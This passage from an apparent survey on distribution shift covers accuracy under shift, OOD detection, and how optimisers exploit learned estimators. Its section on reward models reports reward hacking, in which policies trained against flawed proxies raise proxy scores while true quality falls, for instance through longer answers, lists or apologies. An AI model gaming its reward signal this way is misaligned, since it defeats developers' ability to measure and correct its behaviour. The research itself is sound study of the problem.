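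The proof that the remaining constant is sensible also assumes that the training examples nearest the boundary have roughly the same mix of classes as the whole training set. If the last layer has a bias, its trained value is proportional to the sum of those examples' labels, +1 or −1, so it matches the optimal constant only when this assumption holds. If 90% of the training examples are positive but the nearest ones are evenly split, the bias is zero and the network reverts to predicting 50%.

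### When predictions move away from the constant

The theorem that confidence rises along a ray is consistent with these results. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by α multiplies the output by α. Scaling the input up tenfold would turn the weak logit of 0.6 back into 6, and the confidence would return to 99.8%. Kang and colleagues exclude this case by limiting the length of the inputs. Confidence is therefore likely to rise when an input grows without limit in a fixed direction and nothing in the network rescales it. Predictions are likely to revert when inputs stay the same size and their features turn away from the directions that the weights respond to.

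Limiting the size of inputs does not guarantee that predictions revert to the optimal constant. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues tested was confident on images of pure noise, although its optimal constant is 10% per class. Features that happen to align with the weights can keep the signal strong, and Kang and colleagues report two such cases.

In one experiment, researchers altered images of handwritten digits with an adversarial method, which changes pixels in whatever direction most increases the classifier's loss. The altered images had a higher out-of-distribution (OOD) score than the originals, yet the predictions on them were farther from the optimal constant, and the features were larger at every layer. A network that estimated age from faces also departed from the expected pattern, without an adversarial method. Its predictions moved toward the optimal constant when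 the researchers blurred the photographs, but not when they added impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. More noise led to higher predicted ages. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles, so it processed the noise as strong evidence of age.

It is hard to know in advance whether a given shift will remove the features a network uses or imitate them. The results are also averages over datasets, so even when the average moves towards the constant, some individual predictions can be confident and wrong.

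### Rewards that turn reversion into abstention

A constant prediction can be useful if it leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues let a classifier abstain, and set a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. They trained it with squared error to predict the reward of each option, and it chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same class earns on average

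0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The optimal constant solution therefore predicts a reward of −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. Suppose the network predicts a reward of 1 for the right class on a photograph like those in its training data. If noise moves this prediction a fraction λ of the way to the constant, the predicted reward becomes 1 − 4.5λ. The network starts to abstain when this reward falls below zero, which happens once λ exceeds 2/9 (about 22%).

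In tests on four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the shift grew. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, and they earned much less reward on strongly shifted inputs and about the same on familiar ones. They were a weak comparison, because nothing in their training encouraged abstaining. A classifier with probability p of being right expects a reward of 5p − 4, so it should abstain when its confidence is below 80%. As an upper limit, the researchers built a classifier that follows this rule and used labelled examples from the shifted data to correct its confidence. The reward-predicting networks came fairly close to it. The researchers do not present their method as the best available.

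The design also depends on the rewards and penalties and on the mix of classes. In a clinic where 99% of lesions are benign, always answering "benign" earns 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95 under the same rewards, so a network trained there would drift towards "benign" rather than abstention. For abstention to be the best constant choice, the penalty for a missed melanoma would have to exceed 99 times the reward for a correct answer.

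### Accuracy on the line

Reversion describes one network on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, but other experiments compare many networks on the same two test sets, one familiar and one shifted. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a single line.

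Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a line relating accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set to accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a later collection of similar photographs, accounted for 99.7% of the variation. The figure was 98.4% for models tested on satellite images from later years than their training data. Logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern networks, and more training data or longer training moved a model along the line but not off it.

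The plots use a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a by Φ⁻¹(a), the point on the standard normal curve with probability a below it. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that explains why a line might appear on this scale. Two classes form round normal clouds in d dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. Its accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where m is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary and σ is the spread of the cloud. A shift multiplies the positions of the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In many dimensions a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary, so this last change hardly affects accuracy. That leaves

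Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data has about 81.5% on shifted data, and one with 99% has about 94.8%. The more accurate model is better on both, but its error rate rises fivefold. A precise line makes the loss of accuracy predictable and does nothing to make it small.

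The model also predicts when the line should fail. If the clouds are stretched in some directions and the shift adds equal noise in all of them, classifiers that are equally accurate on familiar data can lose different amounts of accuracy. For CIFAR-10 images with noise of this kind, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. Matching the noise to the correlations in the images raised this to 93%.

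Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals was therefore almost no help in choosing between the models. The variation remained after averaging each kind of model over ten training runs.

### How general the line is

Later work disputes that the line holds for shifts in general. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the popular benchmarks show a line because they leave out the shifts in which a learned shortcut starts to lead to wrong predictions. If so, the line is partly a result of which test sets researchers have collected.

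Even when models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on a shifted test set overall, this trend can fail on parts of the test set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* used a search method called OODSelect to find such subsets. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average accuracy there was high. A model can be 2 percentage points less accurate than its rival on three quarters of patients and still come out 1 point ahead overall if it is 10 points more accurate on the rest. A search over many possible subsets will find some bad ones by chance, so the stronger evidence is that the images within each subset were related in content.

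Label noise can reverse the positive correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that this can happen when models memorise wrongly labelled examples and the data have many features irrelevant to the task. Adding training data can make this worse.

A plot of classifiers' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data can also show a line for a trivial reason. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether working adults in California earned more than $50,000, then tested them on other states and Puerto Rico. When they replaced the original tables with text embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text), many of the classifiers gave the same answer for everyone. In one comparison with Puerto Rico, 62%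 of the settings they tried produced such a classifier. These classifiers have identical accuracies, so they fall on a single point of the plot, and a line through that point and the remaining points fits deceptively well. The same classifiers were also among the most accurate in Puerto Rico, where most people in the data earned less than $50,000.

For language models, success on one shifted test set does not reliably predict success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested each model on seven other datasets at many points during training. Scores on all the datasets tend to rise as a model learns the task, so they subtracted the score predicted from each checkpoint's accuracy on data like its training data, then measured how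 the remainders correlated between test sets. The correlation between the same two test sets could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another, with no clear trend by model size. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 86% on one shifted set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The experiments covered a single task, at most 128 training examples and models that are now old, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

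### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital that receives a model usually has many of its own scans but few confirmed diagnoses, so it would like to estimate the model's accuracy from the scans alone. One method, average thresholded confidence, uses familiar examples to set a confidence threshold so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. If the model is 90% accurate, 90% of those examples are above the threshold. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy. Another method measures how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. This agreement rate often follows the same line as accuracy.

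*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Each method's score was the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies, where 1 means the method put the models in exactly the right order.

| Shifted dataset | Kind of shift | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
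|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise and blur | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Repeated data collection | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| iWildCam | New wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert | Worst-served patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Both methods did well on artificial corruptions, the shifts that earlier studies had tested most often. On the tissue slides, where Miller and colleagues had found no linear trend, agreement ranked the models in roughly the reverse of their true order. The hardest cases were subgroups for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, classifiers that have learned to associate blond hair with women confidently label blond men as not blond, so neither low confidence nor disagreement reveals the errors. When Yu and colleagues split another dataset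 by object class, which introduced no such shortcut, the methods worked again. Even when a method ranks models correctly, its estimates of their accuracies can be far off.

*ALSA* (2025) estimates a classifier's accuracy directly from the pattern of its logits. Its average error stayed below 10 percentage points on every dataset tested, while each rival method exceeded 10 on at least one. However, no method of this kind can have a general guarantee, because a model would have different accuracies on the same unlabelled inputs under Zhao's two labelling rules.

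### Perplexity and accuracy

Developers often compare language models by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity depends on both whether a model is right and how sure it is. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* how accuracy and confidence can diverge under distribution shift.

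Take a yes-or-no task and a model that gives its chosen answer probability c every time. If its accuracy is a, the log of its perplexity is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has a log perplexity of 0.93 (lower is better). A model that has reverted completely to 50% for each answer scores better, at 0.69, although it is only guessing. A model with 99% confidence needs an accuracy above 85% to score better than guessing.

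Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They saved the model every 100 steps and tested each version on new strings of lengths seen in training and on strings of 128 bits. On the shorter strings, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity reliably meant higher accuracy. On the 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive. The most accurate version on those strings had one of the worst perplexities, so a developer choosing by perplexity would have rejected it.

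Averaging over a long text can also hide errors. Suppose a model must copy 1,000 bits and gives one correct bit a probability of 0.1%. The copy is wrong, yet that bit adds just 0.007 to the log perplexity. The researchers prove, for a wide class of transformers, that if a model can copy every opening stretch of some endless string with certainty, it must miscopy other long strings while its log perplexity on them tends to zero. When they asked Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, to copy a row of zeros ending in a one, its behavior was broadly in line with the proof.

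### Does broad training remove the problem?

One response to these results is to train on almost everything, which shrinks region A, the part of the target distribution that training never reached. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. It also moved models to a different line relating the two accuracies for wildlife photographs from new cameras, but for satellite images models stayed on the same line. They conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with unfamiliar wildlife cameras but add little for satellites, which always look straight down. If so, broader training data help when they cover the particular shift.

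A model may seem robust to unfamiliar inputs because its training data already included similar ones. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examines CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a vast collection of captioned images from the internet. Standard tests of shift train a model on one kind of image, such as photographs, and test it on another, such as sketches. CLIP does well on these tests without any training for the task. The study suggests that its pretraining data may already contain such images, in which case the tests no longer measure behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

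When a company doesn't disclose its training data, outside researchers need another way to measure how far inputs are from that data. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) ranks distorted images by how much each distortion lowers human accuracy. Models were usually more accurate than people on clear images, but people often did better under heavy blur. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, made the most consistently human-like errors, though none agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. Human difficulty is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity to a model, because a distortion that people find hard may be common in the training set.

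Broader training can also make some predictions worse. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on images in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. Training on more kinds of misleading cue raised accuracy on kinds the models had not seen, which is evidence that they learned something general. But accuracy on ordinary images fell, perhaps because the same cues help there.

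For some tasks, a training set can contain only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are about 131,000 strings of up to 16 bits, but 3 × 10³⁸ strings of 128 bits. A model that answers reliably on the long strings must therefore have learned a rule that also works on strings outside its training data.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It is part of a series of tests designed to be new to AI systems yet manageable for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task in the previous version, and that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%.

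When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% in these setups, and 95.8% on the previous version of the test, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

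The two setups differ in what the model can remember. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted one preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain to preserving reasoning and condensing histories. ARC Prize replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that it uses one standard setup to keep comparisons fair. For GPT-6 Astra, the 37-percentage-point difference between setups cannot come from training data, since the model is the same in both. Some of the low scores in the spring may therefore reflect lost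 memory more than unfamiliar games.

Even in the standard setup, scores on games that nobody had explained to the models rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months. Newer models may extrapolate further from the same kinds of training data, or they may have trained on many more puzzles and games with similar mechanics. The particular test games could be new to the models in either case. We can't tell which explanation is right from the score alone, because both predict a higher score and it doesn't measure how far the games are from the training data.

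The games also let a model collect evidence as it plays, because the result of each move is an example from the target distribution. The networks in Kang and colleagues' experiments could not do this with a single noisy photograph. ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra writing down the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules, and the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. To separate coverage from extrapolation, researchers would need models with fully known training data that differ only in whether they trained on similar games. They would then have to compare the models on new games at several measured distances from that data.

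## Experiments: when an optimiser searches a learned estimator

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the shifted inputs. In many systems an optimiser chooses them instead, by searching for the input with the highest predicted value. This happens, for example, when a chatbot is trained to score well with a reward model. Such a search creates its own distribution shift, and it favours inputs whose value the estimator overestimates.

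### Why the winner is overestimated

Suppose n candidates are equally good, and the estimator's errors e₁ to e_n are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The candidate with the highest prediction is then simply the one with the largest error. For any t > 0,

exp(t · E[max eᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(t · max eᵢ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t eᵢ)] = n · exp(t²s²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of n positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t bounds the winner's expected overestimate by (ln n)/t + ts²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/s, where it equals

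s√(2 ln n)

For 10 candidates, the bound is 2.15s and the exact value is 1.54s. For 1,000 candidates, they are 3.72s and 3.24s. The estimator is unbiased on average over the candidates, so the overestimate comes entirely from choosing the highest prediction.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where a chosen project tends to disappoint even if every forecast was unbiased. The effect weakens as the options' true values move further apart, because the option chosen is then usually the best one. In a corrected table (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the expected disappointment with three options is 0.85 standard deviations if their true values are equal, 0.54 if they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart.

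Errors are rarely equal in size. Suppose 990 of 1,000 equally good candidates have errors with standard deviation 1, and the other ten, which resemble little in the training data, have errors with standard deviation 5. The optimiser picks one of those ten about 95% of the time, and the expected overestimate for its pick is about 7.7, compared with 3.2 if all the errors had standard deviation 1. Even if the ten were 2 units worse than the rest, it would still pick one of them about 80% of the time. The search therefore moves to where errors are largest, which is often where there is little data, as *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out for actions that a dataset hardly covers.

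Kang and colleagues found that predictions drift towards an average answer on inputs unlike the training data. A search would generally gain little by moving to such inputs, but a single one with a mistakenly good score is enough to mislead it.

### The gold reward model experiments

Developers fit a reward model to comparisons in which people say which of two responses they prefer. They then adjust a language model, called the policy, so that its responses score highly. Measuring whether people like the new responses takes many more comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting these by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs.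 They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

The researchers used two optimisers. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters step by step. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged policy and returns the one the proxy scores highest. For both, they measured distance as the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the starting one.

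For best-of-n this distance has a formula. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the starting policy's responses that score below it. Ranks are uniform under the starting policy, and the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so

KL = ∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The KL is 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. (If responses can tie, the formula is an upper bound.) By the exp(KL) rule for importance sampling, a KL of 10 puts typical responses in a region that the starting policy reaches about once in 22,000 draws.

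As the KL grew, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d = √KL and the starting policy's gold score set to 0, Gao and colleagues fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy and the optimiser. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has gone at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

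Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for another.

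Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy continues to score longer answers higher even after added length has stopped helping. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward rises on average by half the predicted gain and never declines.

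The pattern also appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. It reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the rise and fall in these methods' performance, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

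All these curves measure quality with a gold model, which is a learned stand-in for human judgement. The gold model can share a proxy's mistakes, and the measured decline is then smaller than the real one.

### Experiments with current reward models

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

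σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term has the same origin as the winner's overestimate. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln n) on average. So the formula that limits how far selection can mislead also limits how much it can gain.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They picked the n, up to 8,192, with the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the square root was statistically preferable only for the larger proxies. Returns diminish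 quickly under either curve. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

Many current reward models are language models that write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges on pairs of short stories, using a 32-billion-parameter gold model fitted to Reddit votes. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on held-out pairs than judges that answered at once. But when they trained policies on the verdicts, the judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two thirds of direct comparisons.

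One policy trained by a reasoning judge reached 803 points and then fell to 501, below the 542 points of a policy whose judge had received no special training. More training could also make a judge worse at training policies. A judge saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a stronger policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

Held-out accuracy therefore did not identify the best judge to optimise against, presumably because the policy soon produced stories unlike the held-out ones. The comparison has two weaknesses. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, and the gold model answered without reasoning, so it may have favoured judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare the best outputs, the policies trained against non-reasoning judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Policies with high gold scores could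 also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated version of a policy began with the same line.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, a flaw that a policy can exploit.

### Offline reinforcement learning

The same selection effect can feed on itself when an estimator trains on its own predictions. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards and cannot try anything new. Many methods fit a value function Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. For a recorded step with reward r and next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

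r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′ and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The record may contain no example of the action that attains the maximum. Its value is then an extrapolation, and the maximum favours extrapolations that are too high.

The overestimate enters the target for Q(s, a), then the targets for earlier states. In a simple model where every update adds an overestimate b to the maximum, the total error in Q settles at γb/(1 − γ), or 99b when γ is 0.99. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes another feedback loop. Neural networks are smooth, so raising the value of one action also raises the values of similar actions, possibly including the one that was originally overestimated. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try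 it.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained offline agents with a standard algorithm on three kinds of data: varied experience from a noisy agent's whole training run, experience shared with another agent as it learned, and a million steps by an expert. In all three cases, the offline agents did much worse than the agents that collected the data. The offline agents' value estimates were unstable or diverged.

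The shared-experience test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The data contained only one agent's own actions, and that agent's value estimates stayed stable. In the expert test, the offline agent soon stopped choosing the expert's actions and chose others to which it wrongly assigned higher values. In 2019, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found a similar shortfall on Atari games, where the algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates.

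Importance weights cannot supply the missing actions, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes.

### KL penalties

A common remedy is to subtract λ times the KL from the predicted reward, so that the policy pays for moving away from its starting point. If r̂(y) is the predicted reward of response y, the optimal policy gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(r̂(y)/λ)

where π₀ is the starting policy. Overestimating a response by 1 therefore multiplies its odds by e^(1/λ), which is 2.7 for λ = 1 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this to derive an exact expression for the true reward lost by optimising a flawed proxy, and they conclude that the loss grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. If rewards are bounded, though, the loss must eventually level off.

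The penalty applies equally to useful and harmful changes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores at any given KL than those trained without it, but about the same gold scores. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

A strong penalty can also prevent real gains. When Raychev and colleagues lowered a setting that plays the role of λ from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The estimated KL at the higher peak was only about 0.9, so these runs may have ended well before the decline. The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests a budget that grows with ln(pM). A smaller budget gives up gains the data could support, and a larger one adds risk without raising the maximum gain. But p is hard to measure,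 and optimisers differ in how much KL they use, so a budget set for one may not suit another.

### Pessimistic value estimates

Another approach lowers the estimates that are likely to be wrong. In the example with 1,000 candidates, subtracting two standard deviations from each prediction reduces the chance that one of the ten unfamiliar candidates wins from 95% to about 12%. This requires knowing which predictions are uncertain, and it will also pass over unfamiliar candidates that are better.

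Fujimoto and colleagues combined pessimism with a restriction on the search. Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to propose actions similar to those in the record, allows small adjustments to them, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It also trains two value networks and uses, in the target,

λ min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁, Q₂)

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and a high λ penalises actions on which the networks disagree. BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the data-collecting agent on every task. Direct imitation beat BCQ on expert data, but BCQ did much better when the demonstrations were noisy. The researchers also proved that a simpler version of BCQ, for finite problems without randomness, does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any recorded state, provided the recorded sequences have no gaps.

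Conservative Q-learning lets the policy choose any action. *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how it adds a training term that lowers the values of actions the current policy prefers and raises the values of recorded actions. The policy can still choose an unrecorded action, but only if that action's estimated advantage outweighs the penalty.

### Ensembles of reward models

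Averaging several reward models cancels errors that differ between them. If J models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound how much the average score from several models overestimates the highest-scoring of n responses. Apart from any constant offset, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v ln n) if the error in the averaged score has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For n = 32, the bound is 2.6σ for one model, where σ² is the value of v for that model, and 1.2σ for five independent models. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 2.0σ for five models, and adding more cannot reduce it below about 1.9σ.

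Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the members of an ensemble need to be. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times to make 25 reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons, but they disagreed about optimised responses, especially across pretraining runs. In a summarisation task judged by a larger reward model, the summary that a single reward model ranked best of 64 beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles of five raised this to 87.3% when the members shared a pretraining run and to 90% when they came from different runs.

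The ensembles failed where every member made the same mistake. Lists appeared in about 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data, but in roughly half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved to regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

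A theorem from Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows that, as an ensemble grows, its policy approaches the one that would result from optimising the members' average estimate, including any bias they share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training on school mathematics problems was smoother with several evaluators than with one. With prolonged training, however, the ensemble's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

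Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement has given results only slightly different from taking the mean, though both might seem safer. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best method or close to it. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The chosen answer was correct 10.0% of the time with the mean and 10.8% with either the minimum or the penalty, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the best single judge, it was correct 7.5% of the time. Correct answers were scarce because the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

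These rules cannot penalise an error that all the members share. If every judge overrates apologies by one point, their scores are the same as if apologies deserved one point more, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

### Fresh labels

Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements of the optimised policy's current responses. Developers can add these judgements to the training data, refit the reward model and continue optimising, which gives the estimator examples from the region the search has reached. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that if α and β stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d, the final true reward is βd ln k higher than with one round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and adding the same amount again requires four rounds in total. *Reward Hacking in the Era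 of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains.

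## Experiments: how well OOD detectors work

Labeling new data takes time and money, and OOD detectors are meant to find the inputs that most need labels. The theorems on learnability imply that no detector can catch every kind of unfamiliar input, so researchers have to find out by experiment which kinds a given detector catches. Most detectors leave a trained classifier unchanged and compute a score from its logits or its internal features.

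Experimenters usually report a detector's AUROC and the share of OOD inputs it misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Papers call this share FPR@95 because they count familiar inputs as positives, which makes a missed OOD input a false positive. A detector that guessed at random would miss 95% of OOD inputs.

### Scores from logits

The simplest score is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability:

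max_k exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging an input as misclassified or OOD when the classifier's maximum softmax probability is low. They warned that this score is misleading as a probability, but detection depends only on how the scores rank inputs. If most familiar inputs score above 99% and most unfamiliar ones score around 95%, a threshold of 98% separates most of them, even though 95% is far too confident for a guess.

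Softmax confidence discards the overall size of the logits, which the energy score keeps:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k)

Inputs with higher energy are more likely to be OOD (*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). The two sets of logits compared earlier, (8, 2, 1) and (2, −4, −5), have the same softmax confidence, but their energies are −8.0 and −2.0. In a real example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a familiar image had a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a photograph of a house number had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

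The energy score still depends on how the logits behave away from the training data. If they shrink towards zero, as Kang and colleagues often observed, the energy of a ten-class classifier rises towards −2.3 and the detector has a good chance of flagging the input. But if the largest logit keeps growing as the input moves along a ray, as it can in a ReLU network, the energy falls without limit and the detector rates the input as increasingly similar to the training data.

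### Scores from features

Other detectors use the features φ(x) that the classifier computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from these features to the nearest class mean μ_c, scaled by how much familiar features vary in each direction:

M(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

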